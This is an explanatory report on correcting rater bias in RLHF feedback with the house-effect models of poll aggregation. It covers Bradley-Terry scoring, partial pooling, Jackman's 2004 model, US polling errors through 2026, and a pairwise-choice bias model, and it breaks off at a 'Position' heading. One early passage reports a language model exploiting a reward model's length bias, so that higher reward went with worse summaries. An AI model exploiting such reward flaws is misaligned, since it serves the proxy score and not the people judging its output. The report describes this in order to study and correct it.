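# Correcting rater bias in human feedback with the methods of poll aggregation

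## Human feedback and the ways raters differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to predict text, so it reproduces what its training text contained, including false and abusive passages. To improve its answers, developers pay people to judge them, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well on the second model. Researchers call the people who judge annotators, labellers or judges, and this report uses "rater" for all of them.

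Raters disagree a great deal, partly through carelessness, partly through lasting habits such as marking everything low, and partly because they want different things from a machine. Poll aggregators, who combine many polling firms' surveys into one estimate, have a similar problem with firms that lean one way or the other, and they have a well-tried statistical method for handling it. Whether that method suits raters depends on why they differ, which is harder to find out than how much they differ.

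### From judgements to training pressure

Raters judge answers in two ways. A rating scores a single answer, for example on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A pairwise choice picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps the ratings as supplementary data. Some interfaces let raters grade how much better one answer is, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter. Developers can also train on ratings, either by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one and recording a win for the first, or by fitting the second model to predict the ratings.

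*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that later work treats as standard. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model GPT-3 to imitate. Next, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise choices. The team used these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. A penalty limited how far it could move from the starting model.

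Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that when several raters have judged the same answers, someone has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, before fitting the reward model.

Errors in the reward model matter because the last step of training searches for whatever raises the score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this by training a series of summarisation models, each with more freedom to pursue the reward, and asking raters to compare their output with reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more of it lowered their quality, until higher rewards went with summaries that raters judged worse. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred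 it only 62.6% of the time. A bias of that size would distort a single estimate in a survey, but a language model trained on the reward can learn to exploit it.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the missing rater

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

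P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks A. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2*, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 0.73.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. In the example, −log P is 0.31 for a rater who picks A and 1.31 for a rater who picks B, so an improbable choice has more influence on the scores.

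Each entry in this calculation contains a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer, but doesn't identify the rater who chose between them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a paper on correcting for individual raters, observes that the standard pooled likelihood "drops the annotator index". The basic formula treats all raters as identical, with the same level of noise, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes before turning to variants with a reliability parameter for each rater. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes how the pipeline averages the raters' individual probabilities of preferring A to B into one pooled probability, which the reward model then fits.

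Pooling comparisons can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose ten raters compare long answers with short ones, and seven always pick the long answer while three always pick the short one. The pooled probability of picking the long answer is 0.7, so the best-fitting difference in reward score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference is the same if all ten raters lean mildly towards length and each picks the long answer seven times in ten, even though that group has no standing disagreement.

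Disagreement on this scale is common. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that raters held opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Reward models trained on these data predicted about as wide a margin between the two responses on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when the training used every rater's label and not just the majority's.

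In one study, however, most of what the reward model learned was common to all the raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, fitted reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in the fitting. But the pool was narrow, because they had chosen the raters with a screening test and trained them for the project. The team described the outcome as alignment to the preferences of a "specific group of people".

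### Four sources of difference

Random error has no consistent direction and does not persist from one rating to the next. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A greeting gives a rater little to have a preference about, but the rater still had to enter a score. Such inconsistency is common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

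Collecting more ratings averages out random error, but some differences in ratings may not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions, which would produce variation that is neither random nor a fixed trait of the rater. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. The scale's upper limit may explain part of that gap, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the average across careful and careless raters may differ from the average across careful raters alone.

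Systematic bias is a persistent tendency in a rater's scores that is unrelated to the merits of the answer. Raj describes how raters use a 0–100 scale differently: some squeeze their scores into a narrow band, some spread them out, and some start from a higher or lower baseline. Two numbers capture most of these differences. The offset is the constant amount by which a rater scores above or below the average rater, and the slope is how strongly the rater's score responds to quality. If one rater gives three answers 80, 70 and 60 and another gives them 60, 50 and 40, they differ only in offset. Xu and Jurgens report research that links the personality traits of agreeableness and conscientiousness with lenient scoring.

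*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a measurement model to hate-speech ratings and estimates a "severity" for each rater. Raters with high severity have a higher threshold for marking a comment as hateful. The estimate would be the same whether that threshold came from a habit in how the rater fills in forms or from a considered belief about where hate speech begins.

Raters who interpret the instructions differently will also give biased answers, and the remedy is clearer instructions. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, raters are asked which answer is more helpful, and one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. They stress that such differences are hard to catch. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

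The last source of disagreement is difference of opinion, where raters understand the task in the same way and work carefully but want different things. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts judging the safety of AI systems for mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. An average of two philosophies may not be a treatment that any clinician would defend. Most cases are more ordinary. When asked to compare answers about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters in MultiPref split between one of 356 words and one of 53. Zhang and colleagues judged that verbosity played a part in 38% of the disputes they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. However, they inferred these causes by reading the pairs, and when three of them labelled the same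 examples, they agreed only moderately. Some raters who chose the longer necklace answer may have liked the detail, while others may have taken its length as a sign of effort.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the "true label" of an item. This definition works only once somebody has settled the target, which is the quantity the developer wants the judgements to estimate. Coyne's account of what raters are for suggests three possible targets. The target may be a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, with raters supplying evidence about it. It may be the developer's intention, which raters extend to cases the developer has no time to judge. Or it may be the opinion of a stated population, which the raters represent. A difference between raters that counts as error under one target can be the information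 the developer wants under another.

### Partial pooling

Whatever the source of a rater's offset, correcting it requires measuring it first, often from only a few ratings. Suppose a new rater's scores average 20 points below what the average rater would give the same answers. One option is to set the offset to −20, but after three or four ratings that gap may be mostly chance. Another is to ignore who the rater is and set the offset to zero, as the pooled likelihood does.

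A hierarchical model allows something in between, because it describes variation at two levels. Individual ratings scatter around the rater's own level with variance s². The raters' levels in turn scatter around the average rater with variance t². Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, estimates the offset as

estimated offset = w × (average gap), with w = t² / (t² + s²/n),

where n is the number of ratings from that rater. The term s²/n is the variance that chance alone gives to an average of n ratings. The weight w is therefore the share of the variation between raters' averages that reflects real differences between raters.

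In this example, t = 10 and s = 20, so t² = 100 and s² = 400, and the rater still averages 20 points below expectation.

| Ratings (n) | s²/n | Weight w | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.8 | −16 |
| 36 | 11.1 | 0.9 | −18 |

After four ratings, chance moves a rater's average by about 10 points either way, and raters typically differ from the average rater by the same amount. A gap of −20 could come entirely from the rater's offset, or from an offset of zero and very bad luck. The most likely offset is −10, halfway between the two. After 36 ratings, chance can explain little of the gap, so the estimate moves most of the way to the rater's own average.

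The value of t can be estimated from the data. If many raters have given four ratings each and their average gaps have a variance of 200, chance accounts for 400/4 = 100 of that variance and the remaining 100 is t². If nothing remains, t² is zero and every rater gets the average rater's offset. Actuaries use the same weight to set insurance premiums for groups with a short record of claims.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters, who had each given between 6 and 144 scores, by predicting scores left out of the fitting. The typical error was 25.5 points with one offset and slope for all raters, 23.7 with a separate fit for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling, which is 8.6% below the common fit. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting raters individually. Partial pooling beat the common fit from five ratings per rater onwards, while separate fits needed 20 to match it. At around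 three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the common fit. Accuracy on pairwise choices did not change, because shifting or stretching all of a rater's scores preserves their order.

Poll aggregators use hierarchical models of this kind to estimate each polling firm's house effect, its lasting tendency to report higher or lower support than other firms at the same time. An election eventually shows how many points each firm was off, but developers mostly have no such check on their raters. The rater with an estimated offset of −18 may be a harsh marker, may have misread the instructions, or may think the answers are bad for reasons that the other raters missed or do not share. The formula returns −18 in every case, so it is unclear whether a method that corrects polling firms can also correct raters.

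## How poll aggregators estimate house effects

Between June and October 2004, published polls put support for Australia's governing Coalition between 42% and 54%, a wider range than in the results of the 22 federal elections from 1949 to 2001. Some voters may have changed their minds during the campaign, and chance shifts any sample's result by a point or two, but some polling firms also reported consistently lower support than others. Jackman's 2005 paper *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* presents a model that estimates all three sources of variation at once, and later aggregators have kept its basic form.

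Jackman's measure was the two-party preferred vote. Australian voters rank the candidates, and the two-party preferred vote is the share who rank the Coalition above the Labor Party, including those whose first choice was a minor party.

### Pooling two polls

The simplest way to combine polls is to average them, giving larger samples more weight. In Jackman's example, firm A interviews 1,400 people and finds 53% for the Coalition, while firm B interviews 2,500 and finds 50%. Chance alone gives A's figure a standard error of 1.33 points and B's a standard error of 1.00. The best weight for each poll is its precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error, or 0.56 for A and 1.00 for B:

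pooled estimate = (0.56 × 53 + 1.00 × 50) / (0.56 + 1.00) = 51.1

The margin of error falls to about 1.5 points, from 2.6 for A and 2.0 for B.

Pooling the polls works if both estimate the same number and their errors are due only to chance. If both firms reach too few Coalition voters, the pooled estimate of Coalition support will also be too low, and its smaller margin of error will make the wrong answer look more certain.

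Polling firms differ in whether they interview by telephone, online or face to face, when they call, how they word and order their questions, and which characteristics they use to weight their samples. In Australia, they also differ in how they assign minor-party voters to the two main sides. Any of these choices can bias a firm's results, and because a firm tends to keep the same procedures, the error usually recurs in its next poll.

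### Jackman's model

Jackman's model describes each poll as a sum:

poll result = true support that day + the firm's house effect + sampling error

In symbols, for poll i by firm j on day t,

y_i = α_t + δ_j + ε_i,

where ε_i averages zero and has the standard error that the sample size implies. A positive δ_j means that the firm overstates the Coalition. True support follows a random walk, so that each day's value is the previous day's plus a small random step:

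α_t = α_(t−1) + η_t,

where η_t averages zero and has standard deviation ω. The polls determine ω, the size of a typical daily step, which Jackman capped at one percentage point. The walk lets polls from neighbouring days inform each other, so 66 polls can yield an estimate for each of 114 days.

The model separates opinion from house effects by comparing firms. If true support rises by two points, every firm's polls should rise by about two points. If one firm's results are four points below another's whenever both are polling, a change in opinion cannot explain the gap, since true support has only one value on a given day. This works only if each house effect stays constant through the campaign, so Jackman asked all five firms whether they had changed their procedures, and they said they had not.

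The 66 polls contained over 72,000 interviews. Before fitting the model, Jackman found that differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the results. He then fitted it with true support on election day fixed at 52.74%, the Coalition's actual share. The table gives his estimates of the house effects in percentage points, and the last column shows them adjusted to average zero.

| Firm | Interviews | House effect | 95% interval | Forced to average zero |
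|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | telephone | 0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 | 3.0 |
| ACNielsen | telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Newspoll | telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | mostly face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | online | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −2.8 |

These are large errors for a country where half of all election results fall within a range of about four points. The errors vary with the method of interview, but Jackman was cautious about blaming it. The online poll also let people choose to take part, so its error could come from interviewing online or from self-selection, and polls from one firm aren't enough to tell which.

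With the house effects removed, estimated support for the Coalition fluctuated less than it had in the raw polls. It rose by about two points, mostly in the opening weeks, and then held steady.

### The constant that polls cannot reveal

The election result does more in this model than improve the estimates. Without it, the model has no single answer. Take any set of values for true support and the house effects, add 3 points to true support on every day, and subtract 3 points from every house effect. Each poll's expected result stays the same, and so it does for any other constant c:

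α_t + δ_j = (α_t + c) + (δ_j − c).

The random walk cannot determine c either, because it restricts only the change from one day to the next, and adding the same constant to both days does not affect that change. More polls would measure the gaps between firms more precisely but would not help determine c. The data fit infinitely many values of c equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem, and Jackman writes that "the model unravels" without the election result.

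An anchor solves the problem by supplying one true value from outside the polls. If true support on 9 October must equal 52.74%, c can have only one value. But this anchor is available only after the election, too late to help forecast it.

During the campaign, an aggregator can instead require the house effects to sum to zero. This assumes that the firms are right on average, and it sets c equal to their average bias. If that bias is not zero, every daily estimate of true support is wrong by that amount. Jackman made this assumption in a version of the paper he wrote before the election. The result contradicted it, since the five house effects averaged −2.8, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to −1.2. Forcing them to sum to zero would have put the Coalition just under 50% on the day it won with 52.7%.

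The last column of the table shows how biased each firm would have appeared as a result. Galaxy, whose polls were almost exactly right, would have appeared to favour the Coalition by 3 points. Newspoll would have appeared unbiased, although it understated the Coalition by almost 3 points. The gaps between firms are the same in both columns, so an aggregator could still have corrected one firm to match another and tracked the movement of opinion.

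An aggregator can make this assumption without noticing. Partial pooling pulls each house effect towards zero, and since every value of c fits the polls equally well, this pull determines c. The total pull grows with the sum of (δ_j − c)², which is smallest when c equals the average of the δ_j. A hierarchical model with no anchor therefore gives roughly the sum-to-zero answer, even if nobody imposed that condition.

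As a compromise, Jackman suggested taking each firm's house effect from one election and subtracting it from that firm's polls in the next campaign. This can't correct a new firm's polls, because the firm has no record, and an old firm's bias may have changed.

### The Economist model

A US presidential election needs a larger model, because firms poll both individual states and the whole country, and an error in one state often recurs in its neighbours. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe the one they built for the *Economist* magazine. For a state poll, it can be written as

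logit(expected Democratic share) = true support in that state that day + firm + mode + population + partisan non-response + shared state error + leftover error.

The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Using this scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. Near 50%, a change of 0.04 on this scale equals about one percentage point. For a national poll, the model uses a weighted average of the states.

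The firm term is the house effect, as in Jackman's model. Polls that use the same interview method, such as live telephone calls or online panels, share a mode term. If a firm polls only online, the model needs other firms' online polls to estimate how much of that firm's lean comes from being online. The model includes a population term because polls of all adults, registered voters and likely voters tend to differ. Each term has a prior centred on zero, so the model shrinks the estimates for firms with few polls towards zero.

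The partisan non-response term accounts for changes in who answers polls. After a bad week for a candidate, discouraged supporters may stop taking surveys, and the polls will show a fall in support even though nobody has switched sides. Some firms guard against this by weighting their samples by party or past vote. Heidemanns and colleagues used the gap between these firms and the rest to estimate how biased the rest were. The gap drifts over time. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election* (2020), the published version, uses a prior under which about 70% of the gap carries over from one day to the next.

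Using one group of firms to correct another requires deciding which group to trust. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) gives the current model in full, and its equation applies the non-response term to the adjusting firms. Taken literally, the equation makes the non-adjusting firms the standard, which is the reverse of the 2020 description. The gap between the two groups' polls would be the same either way, but the estimate of true support would follow whichever group is the standard.

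The 2024 version dropped this term and added one for partisan sponsors. It shifts polls with a Democratic sponsor towards the Democrats, and polls with a Republican sponsor towards the Republicans by the same amount. The model fixes the direction of the shift in advance and estimates its size from the data.

The shared state error is the amount by which all polls of a state miss in the same direction. The model correlates it across states, so if the polls are wrong in Michigan, they are probably wrong in Wisconsin too. Like Jackman's constant, this error cannot be found by comparing polls, because every poll in the state contains it. The model assumes in advance that the error averages zero. The error term's main use is to make the forecast less certain.

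Before an election, the model has no result to anchor its estimates. As a weak substitute, it uses a prediction based on economic growth, presidential approval and past elections, and runs the random walk backwards from that prediction. The polls and the prediction can differ, as they did in 2016, when the polls showed the Democrats well ahead and the prediction showed a close race. The model then has to divide the difference between a real Democratic lead and polling error, and the polls alone cannot determine the split.

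Han and colleagues tested how much this matters using the 2016 forecast from two weeks before the election. They moved the assumed centre of the shared error from zero to about one point in the Democrats' favour, without changing the polls. This lowered the Democrats' forecast share in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with it their chance of winning the presidency. The assumed error was the same in every state, but the forecast shifted less in states where the economic and historical prediction favoured the Democrats. Han and colleagues concluded that a headline figure such as an 80% chance of victory can depend heavily on an assumption that cannot be tested with the polls.

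### Reading an estimated house effect

During the 2020 campaign, the *Economist* model put most firms' house effects within one point of zero. The largest were about two points towards Biden and three towards Trump, with wide uncertainty around each. Gelman warned readers not to use these numbers to rank the firms. The estimates are noisy because a firm may have only a few polls in the data, and each poll has errors beyond the firm's usual lean. Even a precise estimate would describe only one campaign, and methods that work well in one year can fail in the next. He also doubted that most of the differences came from the firms' politics, since firms that get responses from fewer than one in ten of the people they contact have many reasonable ways to adjust for the rest.

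The identification problem is another reason for caution. Before the election, a house effect of zero means that a firm's results are close to those of other firms, which suggests accuracy only if the other firms are accurate.

House effects can still matter more than chance. *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, by De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli, examines polls from the Italian general elections of 2006, 2008 and 2013. The largest set is from 2013, with 89 polls by 14 firms. After allowing for the trend in opinion, the paper's model splits the differences between polls into house effects and variation within firms. It measures both in units of the sampling error so that large and small parties can be compared. In all three elections, the variation from house effects was about as large as the variation within firms, or larger. In data simulated without house effects, the variation within firms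 was the larger of the two.

They left out the election results because linking a result to polls from weeks earlier requires assuming how opinion moved in between. Their trend line therefore combines true support with any bias the firms shared. This was acceptable for their purpose because a shared bias does not change the differences between firms, but an aggregator who wants to know a party's true support cannot leave out the results.

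House effects were largest in 2013, when new parties such as the Five Star Movement stood for the first time. De Stefano and colleagues suggest that this was because Italian firms commonly weight their samples by past vote, which is a poor guide to support for a party that has not stood before. They also describe an overcorrection in France, where pollsters understated support for Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002, adjusted for this at the next presidential election in 2007, and then overstated his support.

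### How large the shared error has been

An election result is an anchor against which the error shared by polls can be measured afterward, and US elections supply hundreds of them. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared the results of 608 state-level campaigns between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of those campaigns. The typical error in a candidate's share was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins of error imply. The 95% confidence intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls and 88% of presidential polls.

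They then separated the error common to all polls of an election from the scatter of individual polls around it. The average size of the common error, regardless of direction, was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.2 in presidential races. The model had no separate term for house effects, so they were included in the scatter.

Averaging more polls reduces the scatter but not the common error. In Senate races the scatter had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging 25 independent polls divides that by five, to less than 0.6, but leaves the common error at around 2 points. After the first few polls, adding more mostly creates false confidence in the average.

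Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polling firms share errors because they miss the same hard-to-reach people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout affects them all. Errors in different races in the same state and year were also correlated, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.50. Over the full 16 years the errors favoured neither party, but an aggregator who assumed an average error of zero would still have been off by a couple of points in a typical race.

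Some of the error they measured may have been real change in opinion. Their model let the gap between polls and result change only in a straight line over the last three weeks, so it counted any sudden late swing as polling error. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, replaced the straight line with a random walk that ends at the election result, much as Jackman had done. They concluded that the earlier method's error estimates were too extreme by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races.

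The straight line could get the direction of the polls' bias wrong. In Pennsylvania in 2008, early polls showed strong Republican support that later faded. When Tierney and Volfovsky included those polls, the line became so steep that the older model estimated that the polls had overstated support for the Democrats. Across 221 state presidential contests, changing how many days of polling were included changed which side the polls appeared to favour in 30% of cases under the older model and 17% under Tierney and Volfovsky's.

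The reanalysis cuts the estimated shared error by a quarter, from 2 points to about 1.5, which is still larger than the scatter that remains after averaging a handful of polls. Tierney and Volfovsky also found that polls overstated the Democrats by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020.

### The errors of 2024 and 2026

AAPOR (2025), the professional association of American pollsters, reviewed 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. The polls missed the margin between the two main candidates by 3.3 points on average, down from 5.3 in 2020. (An error of one point in a candidate's share changes the margin by about two.) But most of the errors were still in the same direction, and polls overstated the Democratic margin for the third presidential election in a row.

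In November 2026 the error reversed. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. Democrats led by about 9 points in polls asking which party people would support for the House of Representatives, and were on course to win by about 14. The table's figures up to 2024 come from AAPOR and cover two weeks of polling, while the last comes from Morris and covers three.

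| Election | Average error in the Democratic margin |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 too high |
| 2018 | 0.1 too high |
| 2020 | 4.6 too high |
| 2022 | 0.6 too low |
| 2024 | 2.7 too high |
| 2026 | 3.5 too low |

Correcting the 2026 polls for the 2024 error would have made the forecast worse. Subtracting 2.7 points from the 9-point lead gives about 6, but the actual margin was 14. An aggregator who noticed that errors in the previous two midterm elections were close to zero might have made no correction, and the forecast would still have been 5 points too low. Past results show how large a shared error is likely to be, but they have been a poor guide to its direction.

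Morris, who helped to build the *Economist* model, blames most of the miss on the rules that firms used to identify likely voters. In his own polling, people who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris over Trump in 2024 by 5.2 points, close to the 5-point margin among those who did vote in 2026. They also backed Democrats for the House by 15 points, close to the result. The firms had reached roughly the right people but then excluded too many of them. The likely-voter models that relied most on past voting did worst. Morris acknowledges that this check would not detect whether Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less willing to answer.

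The firms may also have overcorrected. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, Rothschild (2026) reports that pollsters had spent years trying to find the Republican voters missing from their samples, and that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 used weights for party or past vote. The 2026 results raised the question of whether these corrections helped cause the new error. AAPOR had already cautioned that weighting a sample to match the last electorate can hide real change.

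A model without an anchor would have made AtlasIntel's final national poll of 2026 less accurate. The poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, when the Silver Bulletin average was 8.9. From that gap, the model would have estimated a house effect of about 5 points towards the Democrats and reduced their lead in the poll. But the election result showed that the poll was almost exactly right and the average was wrong, as with Galaxy in 2004.

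A firm can also be accurate in one year because its usual lean happens to offset everyone else's error. AAPOR found that Republican-affiliated pollsters did slightly better than others in 2024, and suggested that they may publish Republican-friendly numbers in most years. AtlasIntel's record is harder to explain this way, because the firm also stood out for accuracy in 2024, when the shared error ran in the opposite direction.

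Most pollster rankings have too little data to settle such questions. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five firms on six close Senate races. Average errors ranged from 2.1 points for New York Times/Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, but Emerson polled only four of the six races, and a firm's score depends on which races it polled. All the misses of more than 5 points understated the Democrats, so each firm's score combines its own error with one it shared with the others.

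### Herding

Aggregation also assumes that firms work independently. Herding means adjusting a poll to bring it closer to what other firms have published. Firms have a motive to herd because being wrong alone is worse for a firm than being wrong along with others. When firms herd, house effects shrink and the polls agree more closely, but each new poll partly repeats the earlier ones, so a model that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

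Polls agreed unusually closely in 2024. AAPOR found that, in the most contested states, presidential polls of the same state had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on the margin, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points among simple random samples of 1,000 people.

To look for herding, AAPOR compared each poll with the average of other firms' polls in the week before its release and in the week after. If a firm copies its competitors, its polls should be closer to the earlier polls, which it could see, than to the later ones. AAPOR found no such difference overall, and only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones.

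AAPOR attributes the agreement to similar methods. If every firm weights its sample to match the 2020 vote, and most people vote the same way twice, the weighting removes much of the variation that chance would produce. AAPOR tested this by applying the same weights to the raw responses from different firms, which brought the results about as close together as the firms' published figures.

The Italian evidence is more ambiguous. House effects for three of the parties shrank as the 2013 election approached. De Stefano and colleagues interpret this as firms converging on one another's results, but they also note that fewer voters are undecided near the end of a campaign, which would narrow the differences even if firms didn't copy each other.

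Similar methods can harm an aggregator's estimate as much as herding does. If most firms make the same wrong assumption about turnout, their polls will agree closely and err in the same direction, and a test for herding will not detect the problem.

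## House effects for raters, in scores and in pairwise choices

To apply a poll aggregator's equation to ratings, a developer only has to rename its terms:

score = quality of the answer + the rater's offset + random error

A rater corresponds to a polling firm, and the rater's offset to the firm's house effect. The other parts of the poll model also have counterparts, though some match poorly.

| Poll model | Human feedback | Main difference |
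|---|---|---|
| True support on a given day | Quality of an answer | All polls that day measure one number, but each answer has its own quality |
| Polling firm | Rater | Raters have opinions that the developer may want to know |
| Interview mode | Interface, such as a slider or a pairwise choice | Interfaces can record different kinds of quantity |
| Population sampled | Rater pool | A feedback dataset often has only one pool |
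| Sampling error | Random error in one rating | Sample size gives a poll's error in advance, but a rating has no sample size |
| Error shared by all polls | Bias shared by all raters | None: comparisons within the data cannot reveal either |
| Election result | Nothing obvious | No later event shows how good an answer was |

A poll averages many people's answers, while a rating is one person's view. Han and colleagues treat the number of Democratic supporters in a poll as a count out of the sample size, so they know roughly how far chance can move it. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the Democratic share is about 1.6 points. The random error in a single rating is large, and a developer has to estimate it from the data. When Raj predicted PRISM scores with one line for all raters, the scores scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points on the 100-point scale.

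A polling firm's house effect comes from its procedures, so an aggregator can subtract it without discarding any of the respondents' opinions. A rater, however, both makes the measurement and holds an opinion the developer may want to measure, so subtracting the rater's house effect may remove part of that opinion.

A rater's habits may also be less steady than a polling firm's procedures. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search left out gaps below 15 points, so it shows that large changes happen but not how often. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that working conditions also push a rater's scores in a consistent direction for part of a session. If so, a single offset per rater will average over several different ones.

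In feedback data, different raters often judge few of the same items. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), raters wrote their own prompts and scored the answers, so a rater whose scores are low may be harsh or may have asked questions that the models answered badly. Each rater also contributes little data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a median of 67 comparisons per rater in its Community Alignment dataset and 19 in PRISM. Jackman had only about 13 polls per firm, but each poll had about 1,100 respondents.

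A poll reports a percentage whether the firm telephones people or surveys them online, but changing a feedback interface can change the kind of data it collects. PRISM raters moved an unnumbered slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. A pairwise interface would have recorded only which answer they preferred. The analogy between poll populations and rater populations is also weak. Poll models can estimate the difference between likely voters and all adults because firms poll both groups. Kirk and colleagues matched part of the PRISM sample to the British and American censuses, but they recruited everyone through one crowdwork site, so their data cannot be used to estimate how crowdworkers differ from other users.

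Jackman needed the election result to estimate the average bias of the polls. Raters' scores have no equivalent benchmark, so we cannot tell from the scores alone how harsh raters are on average.

### Why offsets cancel in a comparison

Suppose rater j scores answers A and B. Let q be an answer's quality, b_j the rater's offset, a_j the rater's slope and e the random error:

score of A = a_j q_A + b_j + e_A

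score of B = a_j q_B + b_j + e_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

score of A − score of B = a_j (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B).

Subtracting a rater's score for one answer from their score for another cancels the offset b_j. If a lenient rater scores answers A and B at 80 and 70, and a harsh one scores them at 60 and 50, both prefer A by 10 points. A pairwise choice records only the sign of this difference, so it contains no information about the offset.

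Anything else that adds the same amount to both scores, such as a hard prompt or a bad mood that lasts through both judgements, also cancels. Likewise, when a poll aggregator compares two polls by one firm, a constant house effect cancels and leaves the change in support.

Researchers in other fields use pairwise comparisons partly to avoid having to align rating scales. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that these scales differ between people even after careful training, and that one person's scale can differ from day to day.

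The cancellation works only if raters have room on the scale to express the difference. A lenient rater who gives both answers 100 records no preference between them. The cancellation also doesn't remove the slope a_j, so raters can still differ in how strongly they respond to quality.

### A model for pairwise choices

Raters who compare answers can also differ in how they respond to the order on the screen and to features such as length or caution. A model with a term for each of these is

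log-odds of choosing the first answer = a_j (r_1 − r_2) + p_j + l_j (length_1 − length_2) + c_j (caution_1 − caution_2),

where the log-odds of a probability P are ln(P/(1 − P)), and r_1 and r_2 are the answers' reward scores. The term p_j is rater j's preference for the first position, and l_j and c_j are the rater's slopes on length and caution. If a_j is 1 and the other terms are zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

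Suppose one answer is better by 1, so an unbiased rater picks it with probability 0.73. A rater with p_j = 0.5 picks it with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.62 when it comes second. If the better answer is also one unit longer, a rater whose only bias is a length slope of −1 picks it with probability 0.5, because the dislike of length exactly offsets the difference in quality.

#### Position

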